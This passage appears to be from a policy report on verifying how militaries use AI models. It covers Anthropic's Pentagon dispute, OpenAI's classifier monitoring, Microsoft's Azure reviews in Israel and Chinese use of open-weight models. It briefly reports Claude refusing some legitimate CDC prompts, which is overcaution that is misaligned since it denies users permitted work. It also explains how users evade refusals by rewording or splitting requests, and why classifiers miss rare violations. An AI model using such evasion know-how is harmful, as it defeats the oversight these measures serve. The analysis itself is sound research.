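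The rulings concern different laws, so the second did not overturn the first, and the label that keeps Claude out of military contracts remained in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 20 November 2026) predicts that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

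Judge Lin stressed that Anthropic could do nothing to a model once the Pentagon had it, while the appeals majority was more concerned with what Anthropic had built into the model before delivery. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, told the lawyers to set aside the worry about a real-time "kill switch" and consider that the model was unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Together, these facts matter for verification because they mean a supplier can restrict what a model does without being able to observe how anyone uses it.

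### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic said in its brief that it had no continuing access to Claude after deployment and could not operate any monitoring software on it or read its output. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence to the contrary. Anthropic could not view the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, it had to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before accepting.

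The company had a motive to stress its lack of control, since it had been accused of being a possible saboteur. But its account is more credible than most companies' descriptions of their own products, because the government had strong reason to contradict it and did not.

Claude Gov produced some evidence of use, because a safeguard recorded a risk score for prompts. The safeguard could not block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores, which stayed with the customer whose conduct they described. An air-gapped network stops data from flowing back to a supplier automatically, but the customer could still export a summary or let a cleared auditor read the scores on site. Anthropic had staff with clearances, so its lack of access was due partly to the terms, not just the network.

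Anthropic's remaining means of control was training. A model that refuses a request enforces a limit immediately, even on an air-gapped network. But the supplier gets no report of a refusal on a classified network, and a determined user may get around it by rewording the request or splitting it into parts that look harmless. Refusals can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners worked out a solution.

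Anthropic could learn about a particular operation only by asking. American forces reportedly used Claude, through software from the contractor Palantir, in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* reports that an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether Claude had been used in the raid, and that the question alarmed the Pentagon. Anthropic denied that it had meant to signal disapproval. Michael's memo later cited Anthropic's questions about Claude's use in an operation, apparently the same one, as one reason for the label. Asking is therefore a poor substitute for logs, because the customer can decline to answer and may treat the question as hostile.

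Anthropic also said that, as far as it knew, its two exceptions had not affected any government mission. This is weak evidence about how the Pentagon used Claude, because the company would have known about a problem only if someone told it.

### What OpenAI's agreement adds

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of the break with Anthropic, and announced additions to it on 2 March. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI says it deploys them only through the cloud, runs their safety software itself and has engineers with security clearances helping the government. The safety software includes classifiers, programs that judge whether a request or an answer breaks a rule.

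The two arrangements differ mainly in who runs the monitoring and who may read its results. Cloud deployment alone does not distinguish them, because Claude also reached the Pentagon through cloud providers and partner platforms.

| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted uses** | A list of restrictions, including the two that Anthropic would not drop | All lawful purposes, with clauses on weapons, surveillance and high-stakes decisions |
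| **Who runs the monitoring** | The customer's side, with scores hidden from Anthropic | OpenAI, by its own account |
| **Supplier's view of requests** | None | Some, through classifiers and cleared staff, to an extent that OpenAI has not specified |
| **Supplier's power after deployment** | None over the model itself | It can update the classifiers and end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it |
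| **Who has tested the claim** | The government, which did not rebut it in court | No court or outside auditor |

If OpenAI's description is accurate, the company can see much more of how its models are used than Anthropic could. But the announcement does not specify whether the classifiers can block a request or only record it, whose computers they run on, how often they are wrong, or how much of a flagged request the cleared staff may read.

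OpenAI had a motive to stress its control, because it had to explain why it could sign when Anthropic could not. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. The two companies compete for the same customers, so neither is a neutral judge of the other's safeguards.

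The contract's limits are also narrower than those OpenAI announced. OpenAI promises that nobody will use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract bars OpenAI's system only from being used to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control, this clause does not forbid the use. The contract also cites a January 2023 Pentagon directive for its requirement that the military test autonomous systems rigorously, not for any ban on them.

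OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published wording supports this for the 2023 directive, which it identifies by date, but is less clear for "Department policy" in general, which has no date.

The surveillance clause became stronger on 2 March and now covers personal data bought from companies, one of Amodei's main worries. But it forbids only intentional domestic surveillance. Like the general purpose criterion for chemicals, it is therefore a rule about purpose, and the text of a request may reveal little about its purpose. The terms are also hard to interpret, and a classifier cannot be more precise than the rule it is given. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told Scientific American that "whole armies of lawyers" were trying to interpret the phrase "illegal surveillance of Americans".

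The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This limit should be the easiest to check because it depends on who has an account, not on what the user intends. American prosecutors had the same advantage when they punished companies for selling computers to Russian weapons laboratories.

The Pentagon's acceptance of OpenAI's terms fits poorly with part of its case against Anthropic. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might interfere with a deployed model, which Anthropic could not do. OpenAI, however, kept control of software that runs alongside its models. One likely explanation is that the Pentagon objected more to Anthropic's restrictions than to a supplier's technical control. Another is that it trusted OpenAI more. Axios reported that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested to the appeals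 court that trust was the main issue and that Anthropic might set "new red lines".

### Do autonomous weapons need edge deployment?

OpenAI argues that cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons, because such a weapon would need a model on board. A weapon does need one if it must keep working when an enemy jams its radio, or if it must react in a fraction of a second, like a gun that shoots down missiles.

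Other weapons could wait for an answer from the cloud. A signal takes about 30 milliseconds to travel through optical fibre to a data centre 3,000 kilometres away and back. If the radio link and the model's answer added a second and a half, a drone flying at 50 metres a second would cover about 75 metres while it waited. That is too far if the drone is chasing a car, but it hardly matters if the drone is circling a parked aircraft. Edge deployment is therefore the sensible choice for many autonomous weapons, but it is not physically necessary for all of them.

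Keeping the model in the cloud helps because an army that never receives the weights cannot copy them into a drone. OpenAI knows whether it has handed over the weights, so it can be more confident about this limit on where the model runs than about any of its limits on what the model is used for.

However, a cloud model could shape an attack long before anyone launches a weapon. It could read intelligence reports, rank possible targets and pass the list to an officer, who sends a conventional missile that needs no AI to the coordinates. Peter Asaro, who campaigns for limits on robotic weapons, gave Scientific American the example of Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, which have reportedly used AI to generate long lists of targets for a person to approve. In his view, the military has then automated targeting, even though the systems fall outside a strict definition of autonomous weapons.

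Human approval may mean little at that scale. If a model proposes 600 targets and one officer has ten hours to check them, she has a minute for each. Better tools or more colleagues might let her study each one closely, or she might approve nearly everything. Both companies' limits would probably allow this, because Amodei defines fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely, and OpenAI's contract bars the system from directing weapons "independently".

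A supplier monitoring the requests would see the model produce a ranked list of targets, but not how an officer used it. Records of how long she spent on each target and how many she rejected would be better evidence of human control, but those are in the military's own systems.

A cloud model could also help develop an autonomous weapon by writing and testing the software for a drone that runs its own small model. OpenAI's weights would stay in the data centre, and its model would not direct the drone during an attack.

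### A hundred prohibited requests among ten million

Even a good classifier has difficulty finding rare violations. Suppose a military network sends a model 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are prohibited. The classifier detects 95 per cent of the prohibited requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the permitted ones. In a day it produces

true alerts = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alerts = 9,999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 100,000

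Only about one alert in 1,050 flags a request that is actually prohibited. An alert makes it 95 times as likely that a request is prohibited, but the odds start at about 1 to 100,000. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 105,000.

If a person needed ten minutes to review each alert, the supplier would need about 2,100 security-cleared reviewers working eight-hour days. A second automated check could reduce this number by using context, such as the rest of the conversation, the documents the user attached and the tools connected to the model. The table is based on the assumption that this check keeps 90 per cent of the true alerts and dismisses 99 per cent of the false ones, and that human reviewers then recognise 80 per cent of the remaining violations and clear 99 per cent of the remaining permitted requests.

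| After | Violations still flagged | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 95 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Check of context | 86 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Human review | 68 | 10 | 87% |

About 23 reviewers could now do the work, and most of the cases they pass on are prohibited requests. However, 32 of the 100 prohibited requests go undetected, compared with five after the first classifier alone. These figures also assume that the checks make errors independently. In practice, the same request could mislead the classifier, the second check and the reviewer, because a military lawyer investigating a past strike may use the same words and documents as an officer planning a new one.

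Account data can help detect violations when a few users commit most of them. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 50,000 accounts that send 200 each. An account that sent no prohibited requests would produce about two false alerts a day. An account that sent all 100 prohibited requests would produce about 96 alerts and be easy to spot. But if 100 accounts sent one prohibited request each, they would average about three alerts instead of two, and nobody could pick them out from a single day's data. A contractor's software might also send a whole headquarters' requests through one account, which would hide the individual users. Account records can be useful evidence even when a supplier cannot read the requests, but the supplier can seldom tell from them what a particular request was for.

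Request history matters most for detecting the kind of surveillance that worried Amodei. The requests that piece together someone's records may each look harmless, so a classifier that evaluates them one at a time could miss the operation. To detect it, the supplier would have to keep and compare requests over weeks, and that archive would be a valuable target for spies.

Secrecy makes each of these steps harder. A supplier needs realistic examples of prohibited military requests to measure a detection rate of 95 per cent, and the best examples are likely to be classified. A rate measured on commercial customers may not hold for military users, because ordinary military work often involves weapons, targets and named people. If the false-alarm rate on such work were 5 per cent instead of 1, the classifier would produce about 500,000 false alerts a day.

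A cleared reviewer may also lack access to the operation behind a request. She might read an instruction to rank 40 sites by importance without learning whether it is for an air strike or an evacuation plan, or whether a commander will check the answer. Secrecy limits what she can tell others. If OpenAI reports no violations, the public cannot tell whether there were none, whether the classifiers missed them, or whether the staff who found them are not allowed to discuss them.

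### Assurance for whom?

A supplier's monitoring can give some assurance to the supplier and, through it, to the government's citizens. The two companies' limits partly reflect those citizens' interests. A foreign government, for example, has little reason to care whether Washington obeys a ban on surveilling Americans. US courts and legislators can also demand evidence, and the most detailed public information about the monitoring of Claude Gov came from a lawsuit.

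A rival state would be more interested in the limit on autonomous weapons, especially if it had agreed with the United States to keep people in control of them. But OpenAI's assurances would be very weak evidence of compliance. Suppose the company had a 99 per cent chance of reporting no violations if the Pentagon were keeping the limit, and a 90 per cent chance if it were not, because the company might miss the violations or be unable to reveal them. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so a rival that thought compliance 50 per cent likely would raise its estimate to about 52 per cent. The rival would also know that OpenAI depends on the American government for contracts and clearances.

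Other governments may have learned more from Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon than from reassuring statements, because a dispute is harder to stage. They saw the Pentagon reject a written ban on fully autonomous weapons and exclude a model whose capabilities Hegseth had called "exquisite". This is evidence of which options the Pentagon wanted to keep open, but not of how it used Claude.

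The rival could ask to see the requests and alerts itself, but they would show which places American planners were studying, what American intelligence did not know and which units were busy. Even a daily count of alerts might rise before an attack and reveal it.

A sealed facility like the one Cankaya proposes would release only a verdict, but false alarms would cause more trouble there than they do for a supplier. When OpenAI's classifier flags a harmless request, a cleared employee loses a few minutes. If a treaty let a rival investigate alerts, the rival could use each false alarm to demand a closer look at a real military request, and the classifier in the example would produce 100,000 false alarms a day.

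## Microsoft's cloud and the Israeli military

OpenAI says it runs classifiers over the Pentagon's requests, but a cloud company that promises not to read its customers' data has to judge how they use its services from account records. These show who bought which service, how much of it and where it runs. In 2025 Microsoft twice investigated the Israeli military's use of Azure, its cloud platform, without opening any of the military's files. It found no violation in May. Journalists then reported what some of the files contained, and in September Microsoft cut off some services.

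### What the leaked records showed

The first detailed figures appeared in January 2025 in +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, a joint investigation with the Hebrew site Local Call and the Guardian. The reporters had commercial records from Israel's Defence Ministry and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. Dozens of army units had bought Azure services. In the first year of the Gaza war, translation accounted for about half of the ministry's monthly AI use, and OpenAI's GPT-4 for about a quarter. AI use rose sevenfold in October 2023, the month of the Hamas attack that began the war, and by March 2024 it was 64 times the pre-war level.

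A month later the Associated Press published its own investigation, *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, based on internal company data and interviews. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) put the rise by March 2024 at nearly 200 times and found that the military's data on Microsoft's servers had doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024.

The 64-fold and 200-fold figures may differ mostly because the two investigations measured from different pre-war periods. For example, a rise to 192 units is a 64-fold increase from a base of 3 but a 192-fold increase from a base of 1. Both sets of records show a huge increase, but the exact multiple is not very informative because the military had used so little AI before.

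The records also named the buyers, including Ofek, an air force unit that manages databases of potential targets, and the corps of military lawyers. They did not show how either unit used the services. About a third of the purchases were for air-gapped systems, which +972 Magazine took as a sign of possible combat or intelligence use. That inference is reasonable but modest, because an army may also keep personnel files on an isolated network.

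The reporters had to rely on people's accounts to learn what the military used Microsoft's cloud for. An Israeli intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that the military used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate phone calls and messages gathered through mass surveillance. The officer said the military could then check this material against its own targeting systems. The military said that AI helped its analysts identify targets, and that the analysts examined each target independently with senior officers.

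### The first review

In response, Microsoft (2025) said on 15 May that it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm, and had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It also said it had not found that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken its terms of service. It confirmed that it sold the ministry software, cloud services and AI, including translation.

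The same statement acknowledged two large gaps. Microsoft could not see how customers used its software on their own servers or what happened in Israel's government cloud, which other companies supplied. The review therefore could not have found anything in either place. If the air-gapped systems ran on the army's own machines, the review missed them.

### The August report and the cut-off

On 6 August the Guardian and its partners published a more specific allegation, that Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the American NSA, had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls to a separate area of Azure. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. It reports that the project began after the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief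 executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021.

According to the documents, the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data in the Netherlands by July 2025, and smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit's recordings had helped plan air strikes in Gaza, and several said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

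Microsoft replied that it had not known of any such surveillance and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. The Israeli military said that legally supervised agreements governed its dealings with companies. After publication, the military told +972 Magazine that it had never worked with Microsoft on storing or processing data.

That denial is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found. On 15 August the company asked the law firm Covington & Burling to run a second review, and on 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees the interim results in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He wrote that the company had looked at financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but not at the customer's content. It had found evidence for "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.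 Microsoft therefore disabled certain subscriptions held by a unit of the ministry. Smith did not name the unit, but Israeli newspapers identify it as Unit 8200.

Smith credited the Guardian with sources outside Microsoft who had information that his company's privacy commitments prevented it from seeing.

| Question | Microsoft's business records | What journalists added |
|---|---|---|
| Who was the customer? | The ministry and its subscriptions | The names of individual units |
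| How much data, and where? | Storage in the Netherlands | A figure of 11,500 terabytes |
| Which services? | Storage and AI, including translation | Each service's share of consumption |
| What was the data? | Not established | Recorded phone calls, according to people who knew the project |
| What was it for? | Not established | Air strikes and arrests, according to intelligence sources |
| What ran on the army's own servers? | Not visible | About a third of purchases were for air-gapped systems |

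Journalists took many of the figures in the right-hand column from Microsoft's own documents, so privacy commitments cannot fully explain why the company found nothing in May. One likely reason is that the first review looked for evidence of harm across the whole relationship, whereas investigators later knew from the August report which unit, country and kind of data to look for.

### What headquarters knew

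A second possible reason is that people in Microsoft's Israeli office knew more than they told headquarters. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that local executives were not supposed to learn exactly what the project was but could easily guess, because the unit had said it was running out of space for audio files.

Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left the company in May 2026. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that investigators had questioned him over a claim that local management was not fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* also describes doubts about the branch's reports to headquarters and a fear that other bodies were secretly breaking the terms. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and Microsoft declined to comment to either outlet.

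Microsoft published its final account in June, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026). Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* left the September findings unchanged. In it, the company promised better reviews before national security contracts and described a new channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* criticises the summary for omitting the staff departures and notes that nobody examined the data.

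Microsoft also promised to look at how it manages employees' security clearances in some foreign markets. It did not explain what had gone wrong, but an engineer with an Israeli clearance may know what a system is for and not be allowed to tell Microsoft's headquarters. OpenAI's cleared staff could face a similar conflict at the Pentagon, although in that case the company and the government whose secrets they keep are both American.

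### What account records can prove

The storage figure illustrates how little volume reveals about content. The reporters equated 11,500 terabytes with roughly 200 million hours of audio, which implies a certain sound quality:

(11,500 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 8 bits) ÷ (200 million × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 128,000 bits per second

That is typical of a music file. Mobile networks often compress speech to about 12,000 bits per second, and at that rate the same space would hold some 2 billion hours of calls. Or it could hold about 5 million hours of drone video at 5 million bits per second. The total is consistent with the Guardian's account, but also with many others.

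A supplier can learn more from bills for particular services. Sources told +972 Magazine that the project aimed to store "a million calls an hour". If the average call lasted two minutes, that would come to 24 million hours of audio a month. If the army sent all of it to a speech-to-text service that charges per hour of audio, a ministry with 200,000 staff would have to record 120 hours of meetings per person each month to match the bill. The supplier could therefore be fairly confident that the audio didn't come from ordinary meetings. But the army could avoid that bill by transcribing only a few suspects' calls, or by running its own transcription software on rented processors.

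Changes in usage over time are limited evidence of its purpose. The 64-fold rise could mean the army had begun mass surveillance, but it could also mean the army had begun translating captured documents or drafting supply orders, because a war increases all of these at once. An unexplained surge in peacetime would be more suspicious.

Like the officials who visited exported supercomputers, a cloud company can establish who has the equipment and where it is more easily than what it computes. Its records have an advantage over a visit because they are continuous and the customer can't alter them beforehand. But they cover only the company's own cloud, so if the army downloads a model to its own servers, the supplier gets no further records of its use.

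Microsoft was still able to act on incomplete evidence, because a supplier needs less proof than a government accusing another of breaking a treaty. It did not have to show that Unit 8200 had recorded a particular call. It told the ministry which services it was disabling and gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of them complied with the terms. The summary mentions no evidence from the ministry in reply. Under managed access, the host of a chemical inspection has a similar burden to show compliance.

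### Relying on leaks

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complains in *Google and Amazon* (2026) that Microsoft acted only after a public leak. The dates support this. Engineers from the company and the unit were working together by early 2022, and the cut-off came more than three years later but only 50 days after the August report. Microsoft also had a commercial reason not to look too closely, since the partnership was expected to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, according to internal documents from 2023.

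The reporting succeeded because it combined Microsoft's documents, which showed how much data was stored and where, with accounts from intelligence officers, who explained what the files were. Neither source would have been as convincing alone. A regulator with a right to inspect Microsoft's records would still have lacked the officers' explanations.

But leaks are an unreliable basis for an agreement. Outsiders cannot question anonymous sources, who may exaggerate or know only part of a project, and Microsoft confirmed only some of what they said. Leaks also depend on employees who are willing to take risks and newspapers that are free to publish. A treaty between the United States and China that relied on leaks would expose far more American violations than Chinese ones, so Washington would have good reason to object.

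### Moving to another provider

A supplier that cuts off a customer can no longer see what that customer does. Microsoft's summary cites press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor. Moving 11,500 terabytes over a connection carrying 100 billion bits a second would take about 11 days. According to estimates in Globes, defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google by May 2026. The ministry still wanted to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of the year, on a smaller scale.

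Amazon and Google supply Israel's government under a 2021 contract called Project Nimbus. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink* cites leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract, that bar both companies from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if the use breaks the companies' own terms. Google told The Intercept (2024) that the ministries using Nimbus agree to comply with its terms of service. Both accounts could be true, because a customer can accept terms that the supplier has given up the right to enforce.

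In November 2026, The Jerusalem Post relayed an allegation that the Israeli military had used Amazon's facial recognition during the Gaza war on 3.5 million photos of Palestinians uploaded to Amazon's servers (*IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*). If the allegation is right, the military was already spreading such work across several suppliers, and Microsoft's records could have shown only part of it.

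Shared rules among providers would make it harder for a customer cut off by one company to move to another. The companies could adopt one definition of forbidden surveillance, refuse contracts that waive it, and tell each other when they cut off a customer for breaking it. In this case, telling each other would have added nothing, because Amazon and Google could read about the cut-off in the newspapers but had no duty to act on it. Competition law might also prevent such an agreement, since rivals who agree to refuse a customer can look like a cartel. Governments would therefore probably have to write the rule themselves.

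Even under a common rule, the army could move the work to its own servers. One source told +972 Magazine that buying servers would have been considerably cheaper than moving the data to Azure, although others said that military servers alone could not hold it all. A common rule would therefore delay and inconvenience a determined army, and would push some of its work onto servers where no supplier keeps records.

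### Checks on who the customer is

Banks have to verify who their customers are, and governments have considered similar "know your customer" rules for cloud companies. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule by mid-2025, and it is unclear whether it has since.

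Such checks would help against an army that rents computing through a front company, which screening chip buyers does not prevent. They would have made no difference in the Israeli case, because Microsoft knew from the start that its customer was a defence ministry. The reviews that Microsoft now promises before national security contracts are more relevant, because reviewers can ask what a project is for. But these reviews are voluntary and depend on truthful answers from a customer whose work may be secret.

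## Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, may not know that a military is using it. Microsoft, by contrast, knew that the Israeli military was its customer and could switch off some of the services it provided, though it could not read the military's files. Airbnb answers its customers with a customised version of Alibaba's Qwen, which it runs on computers in the United States. In January 2026 the Chinese military sought servers for a command system that would support development work with Qwen and DeepSeek, another Chinese model. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) cites a joint investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives for both facts. Airbnb told the committees that it had never paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one.

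### From Llama to DeepSeek

The first military case to attract wide attention was ChatBIT, a chatbot built on Llama 2, a model published by the American company Meta. Six researchers from three Chinese institutions described ChatBIT in June 2024. Two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The Japan Times (2024) reported that the researchers wanted ChatBIT to process intelligence and inform operational decisions. According to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*, they fine-tuned it on 100,000 records of military dialogue but did not specify its exact applications.

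The paper is evidence of research, not of a system in service. It also shows how little effort such an adaptation takes. Their version of Llama had 13 billion weights. If each record contained 500 tokens, one pass through the data would take about

6 × 13 billion × 50 million ≈ 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations,

which is equivalent to one modern AI chip working for about three hours. No scheme for counting computing would notice that.

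Meta's terms for Llama prohibited military use. In November 2024, within days of the first press reports on ChatBIT, Meta made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors, and Scale AI announced a version of the model called Defense Llama. These announcements show that the American military was allowed to use Llama and could buy a version of it, but not whether or how it did so.

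Chinese military interest has since moved to domestic models, and most of the evidence comes from procurement notices. In an October 2024 notice, the buyer sought Zhipu's GLM models for a military office network. A May 2026 project required DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models to work on an internal network without internet access. Buyers sought DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records in a notice dated 2 July, and DeepSeek for a cyber range, a network where staff practise attacks, in one dated 10 July. An army's doctors and hackers could therefore use the same downloadable model. According to IANS, the committees did not identify any live operation in which the Chinese military had used DeepSeek.

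In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe other requests, including one for a DeepSeek system to command groups of uncrewed vehicles and one for use in "psychological attack". They also found a cyber range notice from March 2025 that, like the later one, used the phrases "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The military may have wanted a second range, or the first project may have stalled, but the notices alone do not show which.

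Some projects have gone further than a request. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) report that private companies have won most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools and that some pilots have begun, but they call adoption "nascent". They counted dozens of documents naming DeepSeek in six months, whereas Reuters counted about a dozen tenders in 2025, as reported by Taiwan News (2025). One tender can generate several documents, which may explain part of the difference.

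| Case | Evidence | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT, built on Llama 2 | Research paper | Research |
| Defense Llama | Company announcements | A product on offer |
| DeepSeek, Qwen and others on Chinese military networks | Procurement notices | Plans to buy |
| DeepSeek tools from private Chinese firms | Contract awards and military research | Orders, and some pilots |
| DeepSeek at a fighter-jet design institute | Public statement by a senior engineer | Use in aeronautical research |
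| Norinco P60, a military vehicle | Official publicity | A demonstration |

None of this evidence shows a downloaded model being used in combat. The evidence about China is also much stronger than the evidence about the United States, partly because American researchers have read thousands of Chinese notices. McFaul and Bresnick use the notices to argue for tighter chip controls, and the two House committees want to restrict Chinese models, so all of them have a reason to stress the most alarming requests. But McFaul and Bresnick say the notices cannot support comprehensive claims about what the Chinese army has adopted.

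### What a developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses any practical way to enforce its licence abroad. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that Meta's ban on military use is hard to enforce once people can modify the model. An American contractor that broke the ban could expect a lawsuit, but China's Academy of Military Science had little to fear from an American court. Export law usually exempts published weights, so it doesn't solve this problem.

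The developer also loses its usage records. Requests to a downloaded model stay on the user's machines, so the developer has no prompts to classify, no risk scores and no billing records. It may be able to count downloads, but an army can download the model once and copy it to all its machines, or get a copy from somebody else.

If a developer discovers that its model helps people plan attacks, it can publish a safer version, but an army that has downloaded the old one can keep using it. The army can also remove the model's safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of doing this to a recent Zhipu model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

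The developer also cannot withdraw the model. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that users had published over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by March 2026. Alibaba could delete its own files without affecting those copies. People can rename a derivative and build it into another product without saying where it came from, which is why the House committees want a standard that would let buyers identify the underlying model.

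OpenAI would lose more control over the Pentagon's use of its models by publishing them than Anthropic would, because Anthropic already could not see the Pentagon's requests or switch Claude off. Anthropic could still refuse to give the Pentagon its next model, but a developer that publishes every new model loses that option too.

Armies may still want a developer's help, and contact between the two leaves evidence. The House committees reported that people associated with a Chinese military cyber unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, and they did not say what the visitors discussed.

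### What outsiders can still see

When an army runs a model without a supplier, outsiders have to look for what the army needs to run it, or for the effects of running it.

Computing is the hardest of these to use as evidence. In May 2025 a Chinese military laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips for research with DeepSeek and Qwen models. If each chip produced 1,000 tokens a second, all 16 could generate about 138,000 analyses a day, each 10,000 tokens long. They would fit in two servers and draw roughly as much power as a few homes with every appliance running. The accounting plans for shared data centres are designed to detect clusters of thousands of chips, so they would miss one this small. Computing is useful evidence only if an army runs models on a far larger scale, for example by having agents monitor every sensor in a region around the clock.

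Procurement records reveal more about purpose than Microsoft's bills, which did not establish what the Israeli military's files were for. A procurement notice can name the model, the task and the type of network. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) used thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024 to work out what the Chinese army wanted from AI. But a request does not show that the army received what it asked for. In November 2024 it requested AI-powered robot dogs that would scout in packs, and Reuters could not determine whether anyone had supplied them (Taipei Times, 2025). An army that had agreed to a limit could also stop publishing the notices that might expose a violation, and other governments would not be able to tell whether the missing notices meant compliance or secrecy.

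Weapons are easier to see than the models inside them. The Norinco P60, which the state-owned arms company unveiled in February 2025, can carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. TechCentral's *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025) says it was "powered by DeepSeek". DeepSeek could be steering the vehicle, or only turning a soldier's spoken orders into waypoints for ordinary navigation software. One Chinese military paper cited by Cheung and Lau argues that DeepSeek is compact enough for platforms such as drones, but researchers at a Chinese army academy consider its R1 model too large for small autonomous platforms.

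Field tests can resolve some of this uncertainty. If drones keep dividing up targets after their operators jam the radio link, the software making those decisions must be on board. Observers learn much less from a parade. The Decoder describes the uncrewed vehicles and combat aircraft that China displayed in September 2025, but a vehicle on parade could be running any software or following a person's commands.

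Conduct in war is the most direct evidence, but it comes too late to prevent a violation. A sudden jump in the number of targets struck each day might suggest that software was choosing them, although more aircraft or better intelligence could have the same effect. Wreckage could reveal more, as the remains of munitions did in Syria. If investigators recovered readable weights from a crashed drone, they could compare them with every published model. Compression or fine-tuning would change the file's fingerprint, but the weights might still be similar enough to identify the original model. This comparison would not work if the drone encrypted its memory, and it would not show whether a person had approved the attack.

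### Three months behind

Some limits depend on denying an army access to closed models, which developers keep on their own or their partners' computers. Such a limit is worth more when downloadable, or open-weight, models are far behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures this gap as the number of days open-weight models take to reach scores that closed models reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

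Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months since January 2026. An earlier estimate, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions, plausibly because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. These comparisons also leave out the stronger models that closed developers have not released.

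For many military tasks, however, a gap of three months or even ten makes no difference. Downloadable models long ago overtook GPT-4, which the Israeli military used through Azure during the Gaza war, so an army that lost its supplier could now do the same work on its own servers. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues for this reason that governments should judge Chinese models by what they can do, not by how far they trail American ones. That is the right test for a military limit, because an army can use an adequate targeting assistant even if a better one exists.

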